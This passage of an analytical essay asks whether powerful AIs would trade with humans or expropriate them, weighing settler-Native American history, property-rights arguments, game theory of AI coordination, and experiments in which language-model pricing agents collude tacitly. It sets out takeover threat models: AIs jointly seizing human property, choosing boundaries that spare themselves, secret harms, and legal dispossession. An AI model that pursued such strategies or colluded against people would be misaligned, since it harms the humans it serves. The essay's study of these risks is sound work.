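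The early preference for treaties had a lot to do with the cost of war. The legal scholar Eric Kades describes in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* how the United States lost two battles badly before winning the one that opened what is now the Midwest. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could win nothing except land, which the government could buy for less. Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that the United States had paid about $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century. That is about 42 cents for every acre in the contiguous states. In 1820 the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre, though it later cut the price of unsold land and gave much land away under the Homestead Act of 1862.

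Anderson and McChesney largely blame the standing army for the later wars. When settlers had to fight for land themselves or call on a local militia, they bore much of the cost. A professional army moved that cost to taxpayers elsewhere and created officers whose careers depended on battles.

This explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Tierney dates the standing army from the Mexican War of the 1840s, and the Independent Institute dates it from 1865. The National Park Service's *Soldier and Brave* traces the Regular Army to 1789 and says that conflict with Native Americans was a main reason for creating it. The army also shrank by about half in the decade after 1867, while the wars on the Plains continued. Other things changed too, as the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870 and railways carried people into land that tribes had not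 sold. The count of treaties falls to zero after 1871 because Congress stopped making treaties with tribes that year, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate had approved. The government went on acquiring land by statute and presidential order.

Travellers who were only crossing the land met less violence than films show. According to Christianity Today's *Don't Circle the Wagons* (2007), Native Americans killed 362 emigrants on the overland trails between 1840 and 1860, about 18 a year, and whites killed 426 Native Americans. Large attacks on wagon trains were rare, and most came later, as emigrants used up grass and game and the army attacked Native Americans more often.

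### Trade under threat

A treaty shows that the parties avoided a battle over the land, but it does not show that the seller was free to refuse. Kades accepts Anderson and McChesney's finding that the United States took few acres by direct force, but he calls the choice between raid and trade a "false dichotomy". He argues that colonists used whatever mixture of purchase, bluff, fraud and threat cost them least. In his view, they would have been more brutal, or more humane, if that had been cheaper.

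He illustrates this with a small game in which avoiding war is worth 10 units in total. If both sides bargain hard, they fight, leaving the United States with 2 units and the tribe with nothing. If only the United States bargains hard, it gets 9 and the tribe gets 1. If only the tribe bargains hard, it gets 7 and the United States gets 3. Both of these peaceful outcomes are equilibria, so negotiators could gain a lot by convincing the other side that they wouldn't give way.

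One of the most effective ways to get land cheaply was to prevent competition between buyers. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could acquire land from tribes. Settlers therefore couldn't bid against one another, and prices stayed low. Settlers were rivals in most things, but they all wanted cheap land, and their law helped them get it. This weakens the case for expecting rival AIs to offer humans good terms because they are competing for human help.

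Competition between empires helped Native Americans while it lasted. Kades notes that tribes and colonists around the Great Lakes had to accommodate each other as long as neither could get its way by force. The tribes lost a possible ally when France gave up its North American territory in 1763, and they lost more bargaining power as the United States grew.

The settlers also lowered the tribes' disagreement point, so that refusing a deal left the tribes worse off than before. Most of this decline came from European diseases, which were usually spread unintentionally. Kades cites an estimate that the Native population of New England fell from 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 by 1675. Settlers also cleared forests and killed or drove away game. In the earlier example, if the loss of game cuts the land's value to the tribe from 100 to 40, the tribe expects 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2 from fighting, so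 it will give up the land for nothing.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) model this formally in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, including threats and disrupting food supplies as well as killing. The tribe then chooses how much to resist, the settlers make an offer for the land, and war follows if the tribe rejects it. In equilibrium, settlers use violence to lower the price of the land, even when they buy it. If outside supporters make it easier for the tribe to resist, the settlers use less violence and pay more.

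The model also predicts more wars over land that its inhabitants value more than the settlers do. If the tract in the earlier example were worth 400 to the tribe, perhaps because it was sacred, the tribe would refuse any price below 70, and the settlers would pay no more than 50. The Sioux have refused the money that American courts awarded them in 1980 for the Black Hills, which the government took in 1877.

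Evidence from the treaties supports Kades. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a theory of force in negotiation against treaties with tribes, and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land. *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (Spirling, 2012) analysed the wording of almost 600 treaties and found that the terms became harsher over the nineteenth century.

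The government did not reliably honor even those terms. In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, and the Independent Institute reports that the government then failed to pay as promised. After a crop failure in 1862, the hungry Sioux tried to take the land back and lost. In California, tribes signed 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852, giving up most of their land in return for reservations. The Senate refused to ratify them and kept them secret, and the tribes lost the land anyway.

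### How often conquerors took everything

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people exaggerate how much conquerors took. The British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors took everything from the people they defeated.

These conquerors lived largely on the work of the people they ruled, which gave them a reason for restraint that settlers in North America mostly lacked. British rule in India depended heavily on taxes from farmland. Around 1230, some Mongol nobles proposed clearing northern China of its farmers and turning the fields into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, is said to have saved the farmers by telling the khan how much silver, silk and grain he could collect from them in taxes. These cases support Olson's theory of the settled bandit, but they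 give little reason to expect restraint toward people whose work the conqueror doesn't need.

Assadi concedes that the United States took more than most conquerors, but he doubts that taking all the land was in its interest. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up most of it without harm. The Cherokees did adopt it, but in the 1830s Andrew Jackson's government abandoned this policy and sent them and other tribes west, partly out of racism and partly because it couldn't keep white settlers off Cherokee land. This gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse.

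The contrast between Jefferson and Jackson is too sharp. In 1802, Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Native title to land in the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. In an 1803 letter, Jefferson wrote that he hoped influential Native Americans would run up debts at government trading posts and sell land to pay them off. Jackson's methods were harsher, but the government had long aimed to acquire Native land.

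Assadi's point about the cost is better supported. When Seminoles in Florida refused to move, the government fought a war from 1835 to 1842 that cost it tens of millions of dollars. But taxpayers and soldiers bore most of the burden, while planters and speculators got cotton land and, in Georgia, gold. Removal could therefore have been a net loss for the country and still have greatly benefited the people who demanded it. Similarly, robbing humans might harm AIs as a group but benefit the particular AIs able to do it.

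Tasmania is Assadi's clearest example of total expropriation that benefited the settlers. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people lost much of their technology. In Assadi's account, the British who arrived around 1800 found no authorities to negotiate with, killed most of the Tasmanians in a short war and sent the rest to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

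Historians would dispute parts of this. The Tasmanians had leaders, and in the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded several of them to stop fighting and leave with their people by making promises that the government didn't keep. The colony's governor, George Arthur, later said the British had made a fatal error by not making a treaty at the start. Force also took a lot of effort. In 1830 Arthur sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled part of the island, and they captured two people. The Tasmanians also did not die out, and thousands of people in Tasmania today descend from them.

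Even so, the colonists got the island's pasture for almost nothing, and the Tasmanians had little else that the colonists wanted. The example fits Assadi's claim that conquerors take more when the gap between societies is larger. That claim is the alarming part of the argument for anyone worried about superintelligence.

### Land, labour and a shared legal system

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that settlers could gain more from taking Native Americans' land than from trading for their work. Kades's comparison of French and British colonists supports this argument. The French came mainly for furs, and Native Americans were much better trappers. The British came mainly to farm, and their farming destroyed the forests where Native Americans hunted. Kades suggests that this difference may explain why the French had more peaceful relations with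 the tribes.

The history fits Yudkowsky's view of the outcome better than it fits the idea of a sudden attack. Settlers took almost the whole continent, but for most of that time they found it cheaper to pay something than to fight. An AI might also begin with purchases, and humans might not recognise the danger while the prices still looked fair. The settlers' restraint depended on Native Americans' ability to hurt them, and as late as 1876 Sioux and Cheyenne warriors destroyed the troops under George Custer's immediate command. An AI with a decisive advantage in capability would not face losses like these.

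Settlers and tribes also lived under separate governments, whereas AIs already work inside human companies and under human law. Assadi therefore thinks expropriation is more likely if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts humanity than if many kinds of AI gradually join mixed organisations. The history of the Cherokees is a reason not to rely too much on shared institutions. They had a written constitution and a newspaper, and they used American courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Six years later, the army still forced most of them west, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 died.

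Settlers were also human and could sympathise with the people they displaced. The Indian Removal Act passed the House of Representatives in 1830 by only 102 votes to 97, after missionaries and others campaigned against it. An AI indifferent to humans would have no such internal opposition, but it would also lack the racial hatred that made settlers crueller than their interests required.

Humans design the AIs and can still refuse to build stronger ones, an advantage no tribe had. Native Americans could only make terms with the settlers while the settlers were weak. The Wampanoag did so in 1621, when the Plymouth colonists needed help to survive, and the peace held for more than fifty years. By 1675, colonists far outnumbered Native Americans in New England and were pressing for more land. The son of the leader who had made the treaty then went to war with them. According to Kades, the fighting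 destroyed or damaged over half of Plymouth Colony's towns and killed one in twelve of its men, but the colonists won, and the tribes of New England could no longer resist them.

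## Property rights: would AIs that rob humans fear being robbed next?

American settlers took most of a continent from its earlier inhabitants, and very few settlers lost their own farms as a result. The argument from property rights implies that AIs would have more to fear, because an AI that helped rob humans would help show that owners can lose everything, and it might then be robbed itself.

### Hanson on robots, immigrants and tall people

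Robin Hanson has made versions of this argument since the 1990s. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he describes asking his students what kind of robots they would like in future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. Hanson thought this was like choosing to move to a country because its people were short and sickly. People who move abroad want capable neighbours who don't steal, and they have little reason to care what else those neighbours value. He thought this was also true of living with robots, provided the robots got what they wanted mainly by trading under a law both sides accepted.

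When Hanson's readers asked what would stop the robots from killing everybody, he answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting an essay he wrote in 1994. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he argued, but "all the blond people might go next week". The first massacre is hard to organise and makes the next one easier, so even people who would gain from the first have reason to oppose it. Victims who are well mixed into society would also hear about the plot early and could retaliate or suggest somebody else to rob.

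In his 2023 Quillette essay, Hanson called a revolution "grabby" if a coalition seizes other people's assets. Any coalition that briefly has the most force could attempt one. Working adults, for example, could kill the retired and take their savings, but he thinks the fear of being robbed next helps hold them back.

The example of retired people supports the argument less than it seems to. Nearly every worker hopes to retire, and workers who robbed the old would encourage the next generation to do the same to them. But no AI expects to become human, so the argument needs another reason for AIs to think they could end up in the victims' position.

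### Property as a shared convention

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, offers one in *The case for AI property rights*. He treats secure property as the solution to a coordination game, in which each party does best by doing what the others do, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road. When several solutions would work, people often settle on a focal point, the one that each expects the others to choose. Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station.

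Suppose two AIs each own 10 units of property and humans own 4. Each AI can follow the old rule of respecting everyone's property or a new rule of respecting only what AIs own. If both follow the new rule, they split the humans' 4 units. If they follow different rules, they fight over who owns what, and each ends up with 4 units.

| | Second AI follows the old rule | Second AI follows the new rule |
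|---|---|---|
| First AI follows the old rule | 10 each | 4 each |
| First AI follows the new rule | 4 each | 12 each |

Neither AI gains by changing rules alone, so both keeping the old rule and both switching to the new one are equilibria. If *p* is the chance that the other AI switches, an AI gets 10 − 6*p* on average by keeping the old rule and 4 + 8*p* by switching. It should switch only if *p* is above about 43 per cent. The old rule is the focal point because everyone already follows it.

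But both AIs would prefer the new rule, and they can talk to each other. Sweden switched all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night in 1967, which worked because everyone knew the date. Assadi therefore has to show that the new rule would be worth less to the AIs than it seems. He argues that once AIs have cancelled one group's property rights, each of them must wonder whether its own will be cancelled next. They would then invest less, so there would be less to buy.

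A simple calculation shows how large this fear has to be. Let *h* be the human share of all property, and suppose AIs would divide it in proportion to what they already own. Let *f* be the extra chance that each AI later loses everything because of the precedent. AIs together hold 1 − *h* if they leave humans alone, and expect 1 − *f* if they rob them. Robbery pays when

*f* < *h*.

If humans own 5 per cent of everything, an extra 5 per cent risk of being robbed next is enough to deter the AIs from robbing them. If humans own 60 per cent, the AIs should accept any extra risk below 60 per cent. The fear of being robbed next therefore protects humans less the more they own, and least in the early years, when they still own nearly everything. In both cases, lost investment would help humans by reducing what the AIs gain from robbery.

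The inequality does not include what humans produce, so Assadi's humans can be "pure rentiers", people who live entirely on what they own. By contrast, Thompson's AI spares its zinc producers because it wants their zinc, and Salib and Goldstein want to let AIs make contracts because they expect AIs to buy human work.

### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi asks why the rest of America doesn't expropriate Alaska. He estimates the state's wealth, excluding what the federal government owns, at roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere.

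Daniel Filan questioned this example when he interviewed Assadi for episode 48 of AXRP in February 2026. Alaskans own a lot of guns, so a war would bring losses. They are also much like other Americans, so people in Ohio can easily imagine being next. An AI may not see humans as similar to itself.

Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921, as evidence of what happens when property stops being secure. The government nationalised industry without compensation, took peasants' crops, banned private trade and planned to abolish money. Lenin predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within six months. But by Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest fell by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

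Russia was also fighting a civil war, which explains part of the collapse. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the Bolsheviks robbed people who were producing things. Peasants grew less because the state would take the surplus, whereas the humans in Assadi's scenario have stopped working.

Japan's land reform after the Second World War is closer to the case he needs. The government made landlords sell most of their rented farmland, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and let tenants buy it. Other owners kept investing and the economy grew very fast for two decades, so people evidently didn't conclude that factories and shops would be next.

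### Three rules that could replace human property

Assadi considers three other rules that AIs might settle on. One is that a single AI owns everything. If that AI had quickly outgrown the rest of the world economy, it would have no other owners to frighten, and Assadi accepts that property rights couldn't restrain it. This possibility is a large part of why he puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at 5 to 10 per cent even if people follow his advice. He guesses that the risk might be twice as high if they don't.

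AIs might instead respect only the property of those who are exceptionally good at coordinating. Assadi doubts that even very capable AIs would coordinate perfectly, and he argues that large differences in this skill need not lead to robbery. A man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand Amazon's legal structure or software, yet Amazon leaves his business alone. But Amazon also has to obey courts and police that are stronger than it is. If the most capable AIs ran the courts and the police, the ice cream seller would have to rely on those AIs choosing not to rob him.

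The remaining rule would protect only AIs. Assadi sees no strong reason for AIs to unite as AIs against humans, since most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war and alliances could include both humans and AIs. He thinks keeping AIs as property would make the division between humans and AIs much more obvious. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing, and in 1804 Haiti's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

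Assadi would give AIs the right to earn wages and own property once they have stable goals. He expects this to improve alignment too, because a company could recover its training costs only from AIs that wanted to pay it back. Filan objected that a company that could make its AIs want this could probably make them do whatever else it wanted, so safety would hardly require property rights. Assadi replied that the first AIs may be easy to align but later ones could drift from their values.

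### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs could easily agree to protect only one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (2025), a page on their book's website, they imagine two AIs that each promise to leave the other's things alone. The AIs don't need to agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Robbing humans wouldn't make either AI look like a thief to the other, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his own hens.

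They add that AIs might inspect one another's minds to check whether a partner is honest. This would weaken Assadi's argument the most, because an AI that could see another's intentions wouldn't have to guess them from how it had treated humans. Assadi agrees that his argument requires AIs to predict one another from past behaviour, but he expects them to keep doing so because neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

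Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to obey them. They predict that people would soon hold nearly all the power, even though nobody could say when or how the laws would change. This is a fair prediction about mice, but weak owners do not always lose their property. A baby can inherit a fortune and keep it while a guardian manages it.

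*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post about Hanson's argument, points out that people may spare the weak out of sympathy, so examples like that one don't prove that law alone would protect them. The treatment of hated minorities and criminals is a better test. The post suggests that law usually leaves even these groups better off than they would be without it, though its author had not studied the question closely.

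Assadi answered the hen example with Katja Grace's point about ants, that animals can't understand an offer. Animals also don't respect one another's lives or property. Filan replied that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, and that people who fear setting a bad example for future AIs could stop killing pigs. Assadi said that most people have never thought about this, but that AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. People who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression was that a larger share of them are vegetarian than of the general population, though still not a majority. If that impression is right, it suggests that knowing about one's successors does not change behavior very much.

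### Whether AIs would expect to become obsolete

In the interview, Assadi divided future AIs into three grades, from A, the weakest, to C. Filan suggested that the stronger AIs could rob humans, who do nothing useful, and spare the A-grade AIs, which still work. Assadi answered that better AIs will eventually make A-grade AIs useless too. The A-grade AIs will then be living on their savings, as humans do, and won't want a rule that the useless lose their property. This gives AIs a reason to identify with humans, which Hanson's example of retired people did not.

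But some AIs might never become obsolete. If progress stopped, the last and best generation could rob everyone else without fear of a successor. The generation before it would foresee this and know that sparing humans wouldn't save it, so it would have no reason for restraint either. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation. Assadi replies that economies may keep changing even after science is finished, because fashions change and the AI best at making this year's toy may not be the best at making next year's. He admits this is speculative.

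He also has an argument that doesn't depend on obsolescence. The strongest AIs may need weaker ones as workers, and workers who fear being robbed cost more to employ. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year, of which the strongest AIs receive 60, the weaker AIs 35 and humans 5. If the strongest AIs take the humans' 5 units, and the weaker AIs then demand 20 per cent more pay to cover the risk of being next, wages rise from 35 units to 42. The strongest AIs are left with 58 units, 2 fewer than before.

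Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors have never been able to do. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first. He also expects small models to remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so the robbers would have to build new small models. Whether the threat to destroy computers would work depends on how well the strongest AIs could guard them, which Assadi agreed is an open question.

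Even if nearly every AI sees that robbery is a mistake, one exception could lead others to follow. Filan supposed that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to seize others' property, and that the first to do so makes it more attractive for the rest. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one starts is 63 per cent. Assadi found this concerning, though he thought AIs might police one another to protect the system of property rights. The American government had a similar reason to keep settlers off Cherokee land but failed to do so.

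### Growing rich within the law

Matthew Barnett, also of Mechanize, argues that highly capable AIs would have little need to rob anyone. Jeff Bezos doesn't gain power by stealing from minimum-wage workers. Similarly, an AI that became better at seizing property would probably also become better at earning it, so it would gain less from a takeover.

The more AIs would own lawfully, the surer they need to be of winning before they rob humans, as in the earlier economy of 100 units. If they also fear being robbed later, they need to be surer still. If AIs will own 95 per cent of everything, a 3 per cent chance of failure and a 3 per cent chance of being robbed afterwards would together deter them. This is reassuring about AIs that face real opposition, but a superintelligence might well be more than 97 per cent sure of winning.

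The argument also assumes that most AIs will own property they could lose. But in the Quillette essay, Hanson expects competition to push AIs' wages down to about what it costs to run them, because AIs are so easy to copy. He therefore thinks that setting them free would cost their owners little. An AI that earned only enough to pay for its own computing would have no savings to protect, and would gain from almost any redistribution. For Barnett and Assadi's argument to hold, AIs would have to earn more than that and save the difference, or own property in some other way.

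Critics have objected that one AI's decision barely affects the general norm, so each AI might as well steal. Barnett answers that ordinary policing can deal with a lone thief, so the norm only has to prevent mass expropriation, which AIs would have to decide on together. That answer works less well for secret crimes, because a crime that nobody traces to an AI sets no precedent. For example, an AI that would profit from a pandemic could secretly release a virus.

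AIs could also dispossess humans without breaking any law. Barnett expects AIs to enforce future legal systems, which he thinks will develop out of today's. Suppose AIs with a majority of votes introduced a yearly tax of 3 per cent on the value of land. An AI earning 10 per cent a year from its land could pay easily, while a human earning 2 per cent would eventually have to sell. Every owner would face the same rule, so the tax would frighten AIs much less than confiscation would. *On Owning Galaxies* adds that an advanced AI could surely find a way to get people to sign away their property in a legally binding contract.

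### Where the stealing could stop

Robbers fear being robbed next only if they can't tell who the next victim will be. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, looting is less likely to spread if an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else and there are no other boundaries like it, because the looting then looks like a special case. A clear boundary also makes the first attack easier to organise, because each member of the stronger group expects the others to join in.

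The line between humans and AIs could meet these conditions. An AI can't become a human, and in most cases anyone could tell which was which. The danger to AIs would depend largely on the reason they gave for robbing humans. If the reason was that humans were useless, obsolete AIs would be in danger too, but no AI would be if the reason was that humans were biological. AIs planning a robbery could choose the reason that threatened none of them, and Assadi's argument does not explain why they wouldn't.

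Barnett suggests that AIs might divide along other lines, such as workers against property owners. This would make the division between humans and AIs less important, but it wouldn't help humans who lived entirely on what they owned.

The best protection is to make it hard to separate those who would be robbed from those who would not. Assadi cites the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime after it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Niemöller had counted these people as being on his side. Settlers in America had less reason to fear being next, because the government took land from tribes and gave settlers secure titles to it.

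A world with many kinds of AI, digital copies of human minds and people with artificial parts would have more cases like those in Niemöller's congregation. Shared ownership would also help, because if an AI kept its savings in a company half owned by humans, cancelling the humans' shares would put the company's debts and contracts in doubt. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent and using the same institutions to keep the peace within and between the two groups.

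This advice conflicts with many plans to protect people. Noah Smith wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much land, and Salib and Goldstein would stop AIs from improving themselves without human oversight. Such laws may be worth having, but each treats AIs and humans as separate classes, which would make it easier for AIs to agree on whom to rob and where to stop. Mixed ownership would also have to last, because AIs planning a seizure could first exchange their shares in mixed companies for assets that only AIs owned. A sudden rush to do so might be the only warning humans got.

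## AI agents in markets: do they compete or collude?

AIs that planned to rob humans together would have to trust one another, at least until they had divided the proceeds. If they could, three of the four reasons for expecting peace would be weaker. The competitors Hanson relies on to resist an attack might join it. A united side would be more likely to win and would lose less in the fight. AIs that could agree on where to stop would have little fear of being robbed next. The argument from trade would change less, because it depends mostly on what human work is worth to AIs.

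### Why AIs might trust one another

On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares treat copies of a model that all work towards the same goal as parts of a single AI. Such copies have nothing to negotiate about. But copies that work for different owners may have different goals, even if their software is identical.

AIs with different goals would need another basis for trust. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest they might inspect each other's minds, merge into one AI, or jointly supervise the building of a third that represented them both. An AI whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is staples could build a successor that made both in agreed proportions. Yudkowsky and Soares think such deals would exclude humans, because humans couldn't design a trustworthy mind of their own or tell an honest proposal from a swindle.

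Game theorists have studied players who can read each other's decision rules since the 1980s. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee. Suppose two AIs have agreed to respect each other's property and will deal only once. Each gets 3 units if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that one gets 5 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's first model, so both break the agreement.

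Now suppose each AI hands the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code. A program called CliqueBot keeps the agreement if the other program's code is identical to its own and breaks it otherwise. If both AIs choose CliqueBot, each gets 3 units. If one AI switched to a different program, the other's CliqueBot would break the agreement, and the AI that switched would get at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

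CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in the code makes it break the agreement. A more flexible program keeps the agreement only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will keep it too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though they seem to face an endless regress, since each needs a proof about what the other can prove.

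The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs keep the agreement. If it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and keep the agreement, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so the programs find it and keep the agreement.

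Programs can also predict one another by simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that keeps the agreement without simulating anything with a small probability, such as 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation can start another, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average, when one program keeps the agreement without simulating and all the earlier ones copy it. This simple version fails with three players because each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the total grows without limit. Collusion among many AIs may therefore need more elaborate methods than collusion between two.

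Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two programs that always break the agreement are also in equilibrium. Real AIs would probably have less information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model programs with partial information, and in their computer experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information led to more cooperation.

The more tempting it is to cheat on an agreement, the more information the parties need to sustain it. Suppose inspection reveals a planned betrayal with probability *d*, and an AI that sees it coming breaks the agreement too, leaving each side with 1 unit. Betrayal then brings 5(1 − *d*) + *d* units on average. Keeping the agreement brings 3, so the agreement holds if inspection catches at least half of betrayals. If a successful betrayal brought 20 units instead of 5, inspection would have to catch about 90 per cent.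 AIs dividing the world's property would have a great deal to gain by cheating, so they would need very good inspection.

Two copies of the same model might not need to inspect each other to cooperate. If a copy expects the other to make the same decision, it is choosing between 3 units for both and 1 unit for both. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

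### Why they might still fail to agree

Today's AIs are neural networks, and nobody can read the billions of numbers inside one the way they can read CliqueBot's instructions. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs could exchange all these numbers and still have trouble trusting each other. He also isn't sure that exchanging them would give AIs an advantage over humans, whose brains scientists can also scan. He is probably too sceptical on the second point, because an AI with a rival's numbers could run a copy of the rival and test it in thousands of staged situations, which nobody can do with a person. But the copy might recognise the tests, or the rival might have handed over a model other than the one it uses.

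Private information is another obstacle to a deal. An AI may be unable to prove how strong its defences are without showing how they work, which would make them easier to defeat. If it keeps them secret, the two sides may disagree about who would win, and that can prevent a deal, as in Fearon's model of war.

Assadi uses the name "treaty bot" for an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party could hide a flaw in the treaty bot and later use it to escape the agreement, and a less capable party might not find the flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of difference in ability to keep humans out of deals between AIs, but AIs also differ in ability from one another. An AI three months behind the leader might refuse to rely on an enforcer the leader had helped design.

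AIs could fail to agree even if they never lied or broke a promise. In June 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. The model assumes that two AIs have no private information, keep their promises, and can bind themselves in advance to a program for the negotiations. One AI's program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise fight for at least half. Bargaining fails if one AI has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and the other for 70.

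An example with invented numbers shows how reasonable AIs could end up fighting. Two AIs are dividing 100 units of land, and each can either bind itself to demand 70 or stay flexible. Two flexible AIs split the land evenly, and a flexible AI facing a demand for 70 settles for 30. If both demand 70, they fight and end up with 10 each. An AI that thinks the other has a 60 per cent chance of staying flexible expects an average of 46 units from demanding 70 and 42 from staying flexible. It therefore demands 70, and if the other AI reasons the same way, they fight.

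The AIs could avoid the fight if each learned of the other's commitments before making its own. But if an AI is known to check for its rival's commitments, the rival has a reason to make a large demand first. DiGiovanni points out that an AI might therefore avoid learning about its rival's commitments until it has made its own, and that the rival might do the same.

The model has only two AIs, so it leaves out the value of a good reputation. DiGiovanni also doesn't estimate how often bargaining would fail. Failure wouldn't necessarily help humans, because two AIs that couldn't agree on how to divide human land might fight a war on it.

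### Raising prices without talking

AIs already interact in markets, where sellers face a milder version of the prisoner's dilemma. Sellers all earn more if they all charge high prices, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the others. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without discussing it.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Each program knew only the results of earlier rounds and could not communicate with the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that these programs learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Some later researchers have argued that similar results can arise without any real coordination, because programs try too few alternatives. Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the problem also occurs in real markets.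 Where two firms competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer then gave the same task to language models. They told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. Over 300 rounds, two competing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans showed concern about starting a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the subject of their study as collusion that no human designed.

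*Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which language-model firms divided markets between them without communicating. Each withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply. This looks more like dividing up territory than the behaviour in the pricing experiments does, although Ricardo would have expected some of this specialisation even from honest competitors.

Lee tested whether collusion persists when the sellers use different models. Four firms, run by small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set prices for 200 rounds. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times. The instructions were again to maximise long-run profit, and the firms could see one another's past prices but could not communicate.

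Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33. A cartel acting as a single firm would have charged 2.05, raising each firm's profit per round from 0.08 to 0.20. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have earned 0.34 that round. If the others then returned permanently to the competitive price, the cut would have paid off only for a firm with a discount factor below about 0.54.

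| Model | Share of the cartel's extra profit when all four firms used it | Profit rank in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 2 |
| Gemini | 72% | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1 |
| GPT | None | 4 |

The GPT firms' prices drifted above even the cartel price, so the firms lost sales and earned less than a cartel would have.

Mixing the models didn't reliably bring prices down. Markets that paired Gemini with another model were more collusive than the two models' separate results would suggest, because Gemini opened with the highest prices and kept them high. Its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. In markets with four firms, two GPT firms were enough to stop prices from settling. Only the market with one firm running each model was significantly less collusive than the average market with identical firms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that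 differences in patience also undermine collusion, since the less patient seller has more reason to cut its price today.

These experiments are most relevant to what AIs would pay for human help. In Mohseni's model, competing AIs raise their offers until people receive the full value of their help. If AI buyers kept their offers low, as the sellers in these experiments kept prices high, people could lose that protection without anyone breaking an agreement or violating their property rights.

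Seizing property together would be much harder than colluding on prices. Sellers meet again in every round, so they can punish one that cheats and recover from a mistake. AIs might get only one attempt at a joint seizure, and an AI whose partners betrayed it might not survive to punish them.

### Cartels among vending machines

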